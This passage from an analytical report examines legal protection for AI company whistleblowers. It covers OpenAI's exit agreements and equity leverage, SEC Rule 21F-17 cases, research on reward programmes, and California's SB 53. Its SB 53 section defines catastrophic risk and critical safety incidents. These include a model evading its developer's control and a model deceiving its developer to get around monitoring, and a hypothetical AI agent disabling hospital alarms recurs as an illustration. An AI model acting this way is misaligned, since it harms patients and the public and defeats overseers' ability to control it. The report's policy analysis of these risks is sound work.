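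The waiver of monetary recovery is also ambiguous. Under the release, employees give up any recovery when an agency pursues a claim on their behalf, and any recovery from OpenAI for taking part in an investigation. The SEC pays whistleblower awards out of its own fund, so the waiver arguably does not cover them. It could still discourage an employee who was counting on an award and was unsure whether the waiver applied.

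OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. In a letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023 and how often OpenAI had agreed. The answer would show whether the company had ever used the consent requirement to stop employees from doing so. No SEC charge or settlement over the agreements had become public by December 2026. The agency does not usually confirm or deny its investigations, so it may have found no violation, may have dropped the matter or may still be investigating.

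### What the law already allowed

Existing law overrode parts of the release without SEC action. The most important protection for someone holding technical evidence is the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking. It covers contractors as well as employees and applies even if the contract does not mention it.

The Act also requires employers to give notice of the immunity in contracts about confidential information. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but it cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act. OpenAI's leaked release contains no notice, though the confidentiality agreement that employees signed on joining may include one.

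The immunity does not clearly cover the unregulated risks that concerned the letter's signatories. Its wording also covers only liability under trade secret law, so an employer could still sue for breach of contract, although a court might reject the claim. The table applies these rules to someone who signed the release before May 2024.

| What the former employee does | Position under the release and existing law |
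|---|---|
| Tells the SEC that OpenAI misled investors | The release, Rule 21F-17 and, if the report is confidential, the trade secret immunity all permit it |
| Tells a state official about a practice that is dangerous but legal | The release seems to permit it, but the trade secret immunity does not clearly apply |
| Gives confidential test results to a journalist or an outside evaluator | The release forbids it and the immunity does not apply |
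| Criticises OpenAI's safety record using public facts | The release forbade it until OpenAI dropped the clause |

The release therefore did most to prevent disclosure to the public, where existing law offered the least protection.

### Why the terms worked even where the law overrode them

The GAO's finding about sweeping NDAs also applies to OpenAI's terms. Employees who do not know that a clause is unenforceable may obey it, and even one who knew would have needed enough money to wait for a ruling.

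OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled anyone's equity is less reassuring than it sounds. As in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a company never has to carry out a threat that works. If nearly everyone signs and stays quiet, the company has almost nobody to punish, so its record would look the same whether or not it was willing to cancel equity.

The secrecy clause made the uncertainty worse. Former employees could not warn colleagues about the terms they would face on leaving, or compare notes on whether OpenAI had ever enforced them, so each had to judge the risk alone. The company risked little by including clauses that might be invalid. Under a standard term in the release, a court that struck down one clause would leave the rest in force, and an invalid clause might still frighten someone.

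Non-disparagement obligations also bound people who evaluated OpenAI from outside. After Vox's articles, a forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, tried to identify which former staff were still bound. Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, said OpenAI had recently released her from her obligation. Others, including Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute, said they had never signed such an agreement. There is no evidence that Barnes's agreement influenced METR's work. But an evaluator who cannot legally criticise a company is in an awkward position, and readers of METR's reports had no way to know about the restriction.

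### Power over shares that employees cannot sell

Employees of a listed company can sell their vested shares on the stock market at any time, subject to some restrictions on insiders. OpenAI employees had to wait for a tender offer, and the 2023 equity agreement let the company's manager decide when to hold one, how many units people could sell, at what price, and who could take part. The manager was an OpenAI company, and Altman signed the agreement on its behalf.

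OpenAI could have excluded a critic from tender offers without breaking its promise about vested equity, because exclusion takes no units away. It could still cost the critic a lot of money. Suppose Ana's units are worth $1.2 million today and she cannot sell them until the company lists its shares. If she thinks they are equally likely to be worthless or still worth $1.2 million by then, exclusion halves their expected value to $600,000.

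The equity agreement also let OpenAI buy back a former employee's interest at any time for what it called fair market value, which is hard to check when there is no open market. OpenAI could also remove a member if it judged in good faith that their continued membership was materially adverse to its interests, and then cancel their units. Giving a damaging interview might be grounds for removal. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. When members of Congress asked about exclusion from tender offers, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity, which did not answer the question.

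Access to a sale can also depend on rules unrelated to criticism. In a $1.6 billion sale to SoftBank in December 2024, eligible participants could each sell up to $10 million of stock, but current employees had priority over former ones if demand was too high, according to Fortune (2024). A company may sensibly prefer to reward people who still work for it, but under this rule anyone who leaves to speak freely loses that priority. A former employee left out of such a sale would also struggle to prove that the company excluded her because of something she said. A ban on clawbacks, such as one proposed in Congress, would not solve this problem unless the law also treated exclusion from a sale as retaliation.

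### What a company may fairly keep secret

AI companies have good reasons for confidentiality. A competitor could save months of work with the details of a training method. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make it work, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Even a safety report can be dangerous if it explains how testers got a model to write an effective computer virus. OpenAI (2026) still bans revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and justifies the ban by citing its technology's implications for national security.

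This argument supports an NDA but not a non-disparagement agreement, because criticism based on public facts reveals no secret. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement agreement and kept the NDA, which suggests that it had not needed a ban on criticism to protect its technology. Companies also have a smaller interest in avoiding unfair attacks by people who leave for a competitor, especially when companies cannot respond without revealing their own secrets. Defamation law already covers false statements of fact, though suing is slow and expensive.

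It is harder to decide how much an NDA should cover. OpenAI's definition of proprietary information included policies, operational procedures and staffing, so a former safety researcher could hardly explain a concern without mentioning one of them. A narrower NDA could protect weights, code, training methods and instructions for misuse, while leaving an employee free to disclose that the company had skipped a test. Some cases would remain difficult, because a test result can be evidence of a danger and also help someone exploit it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 depended on a similar distinction, between raising a concern and mishandling sensitive information.

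### What OpenAI and other companies have said since

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern proves unfounded, and does not stop employees from going to government agencies. The company published a revised version in January 2026. It also runs an anonymous hotline, introduced in April 2024, shortly before Vox's first article. The company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some reports reach a committee of the board. The open letter had asked for an anonymous route that also leads to regulators and an independent organisation. A company can also rewrite its own policy, and an employee who relied on it would have a weaker legal case than one protected by a statute.

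AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI its findings. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI is also campaigning for the other companies to publish their policies so that outsiders can assess them.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Employees who sign severance agreements at least receive new money for their silence, whereas OpenAI offered people only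 what they had already earned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and there is no public evidence that another leading AI company did the same. However, exit agreements are usually confidential, and OpenAI had used its own for about five years before anyone outside the company read one.

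## What whistleblower law achieved in finance and health care

Whistleblower law has its longest and best-studied record in finance and health care, where the hidden danger is usually fraud. Insiders there see false accounts or false bills long before an auditor does, much as Ana saw the silent alarms before any hospital could. Congress and the SEC have tried to get insiders to speak by protecting them from retaliation, offering them a share of the penalty, and forbidding employers to obstruct their reports. Two decades of research on these measures provide a partial test of the model of the company's choice between disclosing a danger and hiding it.

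### Protection from retaliation

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act forbids publicly traded companies from retaliating against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be fraud against shareholders, a breach of SEC rules or certain other frauds. She may report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, and she is protected even if her reasonable belief turns out to be wrong.

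An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain, within 180 days, to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which also handles retaliation complaints under more than twenty other federal laws. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, meaning that it played some part. The employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If she wins, she can get back her job and lost pay. If the Labor Department has not ruled within 180 days of her complaint, she can go to federal court.

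Trevor Murray's case shows how the standard works and how long a case can take. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. The bank said it was cutting costs. A jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to. A year later the appeals court set the verdict aside again, this time over the wording of the judge's instructions to the jury, which left Murray without a final judgment thirteen years after his dismissal.

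Few claimants get as far as he did. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) analysed more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. OSHA found for the employee in 3.6% of the cases it decided, and the administrative judges who hear the next stage did so in 6.5% of theirs. Moberly attributes much of these low rates to officials who read the Act narrowly and rejected claims on points of law, such as whether the Act covered the employer.

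Employers tend to settle strong claims, so a low win rate doesn't prove that protection fails. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) reports that, across all the laws OSHA enforces, 4,570 complaints ended in a settlement between fiscal 2018 and 2023. In another 203 cases, OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. These figures leave out unsuccessful complaints, so they don't show a success rate, and a settlement can mean anything from full back pay to a neutral reference. The earlier illustration gave Ana an even chance of recovering her pay if her employer retaliated, which looks high for a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant.

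### A share of the money

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when contractors were cheating the Union army, and amended it into its modern form in 1986. The act lets a private person sue a company in the government's name over false claims for government money. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower gets 15 to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over the suit and 25 to 30% if it does not.

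Most of the money recovered in these suits comes from health care, because Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay a huge number of bills that only insiders can easily check. In fiscal 2024 whistleblowers filed 979 suits, and settlements and judgments under the Act came to more than $2.9 billion.

The Act could apply to an AI company that sells to the government. Suppose Ana's employer sells its agent to federal veterans' hospitals for $5 million. The contract requires the company to report any trial in which an alarm failed, and the company falsely certifies that there were none. If a court treats the whole price as the government's loss, the company owes at least $15 million, and Ana's share would be $2.25 million or more. Even with a 25% chance of success, her expected award would be about $560,000. In the earlier table she needed $400,000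 beyond the value she placed on having the hospitals told, so she would report without any other legal help. The company would argue that the government would have paid anyway. If that were true, Ana would lose, because the false statement has to matter to the payment.

The Act also lets only the first person to sue over a given fraud collect a reward, so an employee who suspects that a colleague is about to sue has a reason to file first. This rule works against the reluctance to go first that can keep a whole team silent.

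The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought whistleblower rewards into securities law. A whistleblower sends information to the SEC rather than suing, and the SEC decides whether to act. If the resulting penalties exceed $1 million, she is entitled to 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects. The rewards come from a fund of penalties paid by earlier offenders. She can remain anonymous by reporting through a lawyer.

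The SEC's award rules are meant to keep rewards from drawing reports away from companies' internal channels, the problem shown in Iwasaki's model. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the agency may pay a larger share to people who first used their employer's reporting system, and a smaller one to those who delayed unreasonably or took part in the offence. After one whistleblower's persistent internal reports led the employer to investigate and report itself to the SEC, the agency paid the whistleblower more than $37 million.

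Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, however, favors reporting to the SEC. It lets a dismissed whistleblower sue directly in federal court for double back pay, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that it covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. A careful lawyer would therefore advise her to tell the SEC before she tells her employer, or at the same time.

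The SEC awarded $255 million to 47 whistleblowers in the fiscal year ending September 2024. About 62% of them were insiders, and 27 of the 47 had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination. The next year, the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275 others, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that insiders will stop coming forward if the denials continue.

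The tips do not show this yet. Two people sent more than half of all tips in fiscal 2024 and nearly half in 2025. Excluding theirs, the number rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000. But potential whistleblowers may not have noticed the change. One year's awards are also a poor guide to policy, because two whistleblowers shared about $98 million of the 2024 total and awards pay for tips that people sent years earlier.

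### A ban on obstructing reports

A reward does little for an employee who believes her contract forbids her to claim it, so the SEC (2011) included Rule 21F-17 in its award rules. The rule bans impeding reports of securities violations, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

Under this rule, presenting someone with a silencing clause is itself an offence because it is an obstructive act. The SEC does not have to show that the company ever used the clause or that anyone kept quiet because of it. Otherwise the SEC would struggle to enforce the rule, because employees frightened into silence by a clause do not report it. OpenAI's assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's equity would not be a defence under such a rule.

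The SEC has applied this reading repeatedly. The property company CBRE required departing employees to state that they had not complained about it to any federal agency. An employee who had already complained would have had to lie, or else identify herself and probably lose her severance pay. National Law Review reports that the SEC found a violation even though it knew of no one whom the statement had deterred. CBRE had later added a clause allowing employees to talk to agencies, but the SEC held that the clause applied only to the future and did not remedy the harm already done.

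The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) goes further. The shoe retailer's separation agreements expressly allowed employees to file a charge with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but required them to give up any resulting monetary award. The SEC found that this still impeded reports because it offered employees severance pay for giving up the incentive that Congress had created. About 148 people had signed, and the SEC again knew of no one who had stayed silent.

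Foot Locker's clause resembles the waiver in OpenAI's old exit release, which was central to the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC. The order makes that part of the complaint look stronger, because Foot Locker's agreements, too, said that employees could still contact the agency. But OpenAI's wording was narrower and arguably did not waive SEC awards, whereas Foot Locker's clause covered money from any source.

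### The cases of fiscal 2024 and the pause after them

The SEC brought eleven actions under the rule in fiscal 2024, more than twice as many as the year before and more than in any previous year.

| Respondent | How it obstructed reports, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Securities | Settlements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative | $18 million |
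| Seven listed companies, including Acadia Healthcare and TransUnion | Employment, separation and other agreements that, among other things, waived awards | About $3 million in total |
| GQG Partners, an investment adviser | NDAs for 12 job candidates, and a settlement in which a former employee had to deny having reported anything | $500,000 |
| Nationwide Planning Associates and two affiliates | Agreements let 11 clients speak to the SEC only if it asked first | $240,000 in total |
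| A man charged over a $300 million Ponzi scheme | Offered to help two investors recover their money if they retracted what they had told the authorities | None reported; the SEC sued in court |

The J.P. Morgan penalty was the largest the SEC had ever imposed for violating this rule alone. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the firm asked clients to sign confidentiality agreements when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000, from March 2020 to July 2023. Hundreds signed. The rule therefore protects customers as well as employees. A hospital that settles with an AI vendor after an accident could be bound by a similar clause.

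Penalties in the other cases were small for companies of this size, ranging from $19,500 to about $1.4 million among the seven listed companies. In the earlier model, fines this small add almost nothing to L, the loss a company risks by hiding a danger. The rule instead works by raising the chance of a report, and only if companies remove the clauses.

In January 2025 Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades with computer models, agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The case was mostly about the SEC's claim that Two Sigma had failed to address known vulnerabilities in its investment models, but the SEC also said that the firm's separation agreements made departing staff state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, according to National Law Review.

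The next settlement, with Foot Locker, came sixteen months later, in May 2026. *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), an analysis by the corporate law firm Debevoise, notes that it was the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. The penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement, which Debevoise thinks may become a benchmark. If fewer than a thousand clients signed J.P. Morgan's agreement, the bank had paid at least $18,000 per client. At $1,000 each, an AI company that imposed unlawful clauses on 500 departing employees would owe half a million dollars, about a quarter of what Daniel Kokotajlo alone stood to lose under OpenAI's terms.

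The slowdown may not reflect a change in the SEC's view of the rule. The SEC fined Foot Locker even though the company had begun removing the clause before the agency contacted it. The SEC also had fewer people to bring cases. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) found that about 18% of the SEC's employees had left during the fiscal year. Still, the SEC's annual whistleblower report for fiscal 2025 does not mention Rule 21F-17 enforcement, not even the Two Sigma case, whereas the previous year's report called 2024 a blockbuster year for it.

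### What NDAs do where there is no such rule

The GAO's March 2026 report compares the SEC with three agencies that have no equivalent rule. Its findings about NDAs, including the one on unenforceable clauses, come from interviews with officials at the four agencies and specialists at six organisations that the GAO chose by judgement. The interviews describe how NDAs deter people but cannot show how many people they deter. Two of the specialists also mentioned the cost of hiring a lawyer to explain what an agreement allows.

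The most concrete evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Its officials told the GAO that some people had declined to talk to them, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. Others answered only after notifying the company under investigation, as their agreements required. That gives the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC has declared such clauses unenforceable but, unlike the SEC, did not report taking action against them. OSHA acts against restrictive NDAs only when employers use them to retaliate, though it refuses to approve settlements that would stop an employee from talking to the government.

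The FTC is an obvious place to report a false statement about AI safety. If the company lies about the alarms in its brochure, Ana could report it there for deceptive advertising. But the FTC cannot protect her from retaliation or pay her an award, and OSHA cannot take a complaint from someone whose employer punished her for reporting to the FTC. She would have to rely on California's Labor Code.

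The SEC's own powers are also limited, because it can fine a company for retaliating but cannot order it to rehire the whistleblower. From 2011 to late 2024 it brought 32 actions over obstruction and only five over retaliation. A likely reason is that a silencing clause is itself evidence of obstruction, while proving that a dismissal was retaliation requires an inquiry into motive, which may also reveal who the whistleblower was.

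### Who exposes fraud, and whether money matters

In an influential study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

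They then used health care to test the effect of rewards. Health care companies depend heavily on government money, so their employees can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. They conclude that money motivates employees to report. They found no matching rise in employee whistleblowing after Sarbanes-Oxley, which offered protection without a reward. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said they had been dismissed, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result of reporting.

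This comparison suggests that rewards matter, but it does not show how much. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways. For example, a nurse or a clerk may recognise a false bill more easily than a bank teller recognises a false valuation. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the same three economists estimate that only about a third of frauds at large listed companies come to light. They compared companies in general with former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Those clients came under unusually close inspection because they had to find new auditors when Arthur Andersen collapsed.

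Later research on rewards mostly agrees with the first study. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared federal appeals courts that differed in how favourably they treated whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. Where the prospect of payment was better, people filed more suits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if the additional suits had been mostly opportunistic. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which payment made participants more likely to report a law-breaking manager and did not substantially displace their moral motives. This matters because most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases seem to have had a moral motive.

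### Whether companies broke the law less often

Whistleblower law is meant to deter fraud as well as expose it. Berger and Lee (2022) tested for deterrence in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Some companies already faced reward-seeking whistleblowers before 2011 because their shareholders included the pension funds of states with their own false claims laws. Dodd-Frank therefore mainly affected other companies. After it took effect, accounting fraud at those other companies became 12 to 22% less likely relative to the companies that already faced such whistleblowers.

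The result assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, which is hard to be sure of in the years after a financial crisis, when Congress was rewriting financial regulation as a whole. However, the measured drop in fraud probably understates the actual drop, because researchers can count only detected fraud, and rewards may also have brought more fraud to light.

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, found that companies were less likely to misreport their accounts after employees made allegations against them, and that the change lasted at least two years. Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) found that SEC and criminal cases involving a whistleblower began sooner and ended in larger fines and longer prison sentences. Both findings fit the model, in which deterrence depends on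 the chance of exposure and on the loss that follows. But the penalties may be larger partly because whistleblowers choose to report the worst cases.

Other research suggests that companies try to discourage whistleblowing. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies that misreported their accounts gave ordinary employees more stock options than similar companies that did not misreport. Among the misreporting companies, those that gave more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to buy silence, though equity can have that effect without any such intent. This finding is among the most likely to apply to AI companies, which also pay their staff in equity.

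### The price of retaliation and the use of internal channels

In the model, protection raises reporting by reducing what employees stand to lose from it. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested this by studying increases in state unemployment benefits, which soften the consequences of losing a job without changing whistleblowers' legal protection. When a state's benefits rose, employees there sent OSHA more complaints about workplace safety, though they could expect no reward. Fear of lost income had evidently been keeping some of them quiet.

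Most employees who see a problem tell someone inside the company first. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million internal reports at American listed companies, using data from the largest supplier of internal reporting systems. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, although managers might take a large number of reports as a sign of trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

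This is a correlation, and a company where people feel safe reporting is probably well run in other ways. But it does show that the number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a company is. If an AI company announces that its hotline received three concerns last year, the public learns very little about its models.

### False reports and protection that did not deter

Critics of whistleblower law worry that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work can make an accusation and then claim that any dismissal is retaliation. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested this in *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence*, an experiment in which participants played employers who could break the law, employees who could report them truthfully or falsely, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate.

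When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe that their employer had broken the law, they filed more reports, both true and false. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate any single report, which weakened deterrence, and employers' compliance with the law did not improve as expected. The problem was smaller when the law protected only employees who could support their reports with facts.

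The experiment is the clearest evidence for the critics, but it simplifies the risks of lying. Its participants risked small sums and did not have to work in the same industry afterwards. A real employee who lies to the authorities may be prosecuted, and few employers will want to hire her. *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reviewed the evidence on American reward programmes and found little support for the claim that they attract large numbers of fraudulent accusations.

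Agencies complain more about useless reports than about malicious ones. The IRS told the GAO that speculative claims take far more effort than they are worth. The SEC has to sort out award applications from people whose tips had no connection with the case, and it barred five such applicants from the programme in fiscal 2025. This work delays rewards, which makes them less attractive to people with good information.

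The experiment's remedy, requiring whistleblowers to support their reports with facts, would protect some AI employees better than others. Ana has a log that shows three disabled alarms. Her colleague heard a manager call the log a nuisance and cancel further trials, but has only her own word as evidence. A strict standard of proof would protect Ana but not her colleague, although the cancelled trials may be more serious. Sarbanes-Oxley's test of reasonable belief would protect both if their reports concerned fraud.

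### How much carries over to AI

All these laws depend on an underlying offence. A Sarbanes-Oxley claimant must reasonably suspect fraud or a breach of securities rules, a False Claims Act suit needs a false claim for public money, and an SEC award needs a violation of securities law. If Ana's employer sells only to private hospitals, tells its investors nothing false and never mentions the alarms, she has nothing to report under any of them. Sarbanes-Oxley would also usually not cover her if the company's shares were not publicly traded.

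It is easier to take legal action against a company that has made promises about safety. AI companies raise money from investors based on what they say about their models, and a material lie to investors can be securities fraud even if the danger itself breaks no rule. The Two Sigma case shows that regulators can punish a firm for failing to address a known fault in a model. But Two Sigma owed legal duties to the clients whose money it managed, and an AI developer owes no comparable duty to everyone its model might harm.

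Rewards are harder to adapt to AI. In finance and health care, someone has already stolen money when the whistleblower speaks, and a court can order it returned. With an AI danger, the best outcome is that an insider speaks before anyone is hurt, but then there may be no loss to triple and no penalty to share with the insider. A single penalty at SB 53's cap of $1 million would not qualify for a reward under a rule like the SEC's, which requires more than $1 million. A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum from a public fund, but officials would then have to decide how much preventing an accident was worth, using evidence that experts might dispute.

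The evidence on what people lose by reporting applies better to AI. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied workplace hazards, which are much closer to Ana's alarms than accounting fraud, and found that people spoke up more when losing their jobs cost them less. But unemployment benefits replace only a few hundred dollars a week, which might decide the question for a warehouse worker but would matter little next to Ana's $1.2 million in equity, so protecting that equity would do more for her.

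Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so an AI company could forbid its staff to warn a safety regulator without breaking the rule. The rule's design would be easy to copy for AI, because an official can find a violation by reading the contract, without deciding whether an AI agent is dangerous. Enforcement still depends on someone asking for the contract, and the SEC settled no cases under the rule between January 2025 and May 2026, although the rule had not changed.

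## SB 53: who may report which AI dangers

Fraud laws protect or reward people who report an offence, but a company can run a dangerous AI model without committing one. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, narrows this gap. It imposes new duties on AI companies, so hiding a danger is illegal in more cases, and any employee may report the breach. It also protects some employees who report a very large danger even when the company has broken no law. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) puts the companies' duties in chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code and the whistleblower protections in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

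### Which companies it covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning. A frontier developer is considered large, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

If Ana's employer builds its hospital agents on a model licensed from another company, it has not used that much computing power itself, so SB 53 does not protect her. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. That count is old, and it relied on public information about training runs. Companies often keep details of their training runs secret, so an employee may not know whether the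 Act covers her employer.

Once a company is a frontier developer, the whistleblower protections extend to its smaller models. The Labor Code sections refer to a "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, and set no minimum for computing power. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, pointed this out at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). But the Act does not cover a company that has only trained small models, however dangerous those models are.

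### Reporting a breach of law

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024), protects employees in any job who report lawbreaking to a government agency or inside the company. Inside the company, an employee may report to someone with authority over her or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe the law was broken. Her employer also may not punish her because it expects her to report a violation, because she refused to take part in one, or because a member of her family reported one. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights for employees who report violations of SB 53.

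Section 1102.5 has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it covers only employees, whom the Labor Code defines as any person employed by a private or public employer (a definition reproduced in CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*). A freelance tester who invoices the company usually isn't covered, although LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees. The section also treats some client companies as employers, which may help workers whom a staffing agency sends to an AI company.

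The other gap is that section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company could claim that a test result is a trade secret and that it dismissed an employee for disclosing it. The federal immunity for confidential reports of lawbreaking would protect her from liability under trade secret law but would not get her job back. SB 53's own whistleblower sections have no trade secret exception, so they give stronger protection to the people who qualify for them.

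### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a breach of chapter 25.1, or for reporting activities of the developer that she has reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent either kind of report. Section 1102.5 bans rules, regulations and policies that prevent reports, but does not mention contracts.

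A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), the agency that receives companies' own incident reports. LawAI notes that the Act does not define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress.

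Suppose Ana works at a large frontier developer, testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes Ana and excludes a colleague who designs the company's website, but a security engineer's status is less certain. One kind of critical safety incident in the Labor Code is a theft of model weights that leads to a loss of property, so on a broad reading the term covers anyone responsible for information security. On a narrow reading it covers only members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects the wording to reach most employees whose work relates to AI safety but thinks the courts may have to decide, and the engineer would have to choose whether to report before then.

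### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A danger must meet every part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the harm need not be likely. It must come from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model, so a danger inside the company can count before any customer has the product. The model must also contribute materially to the harm.

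The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an accident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would be large enough, but one that killed exactly 50 and injured nobody would not. A fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property, so if a new model wiped $2 billion off a competitor's market value, that loss would not count toward the $1 billion.

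All of this harm must arise from a single incident. Suppose an AI agent switches off hospital alarms across the country, and 300 patients die over a year, one or two at a time. The company would say these were hundreds of separate incidents, each far below the threshold. A whistleblower could reply that a single faulty update caused them all, but she could not be confident that a court would agree.

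The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers people's deliberate misuse of models for weapons, but mostly not for hacking. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack has human oversight, so it isn't covered, however many people it harms.

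Three kinds of risk do not count as catastrophic under SB 53. The first is risk from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Reciting a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk, but supplying steps the textbook omits might. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

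### What counts as a critical safety incident

A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier developer must report to OES. Chapter 25.1 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, or changing or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

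Only deception by a model can qualify as a critical safety incident before anyone has been harmed. The Labor Code's definition is slightly wider because it includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. That definition affects who counts as a covered employee but does not add to what the company must report.

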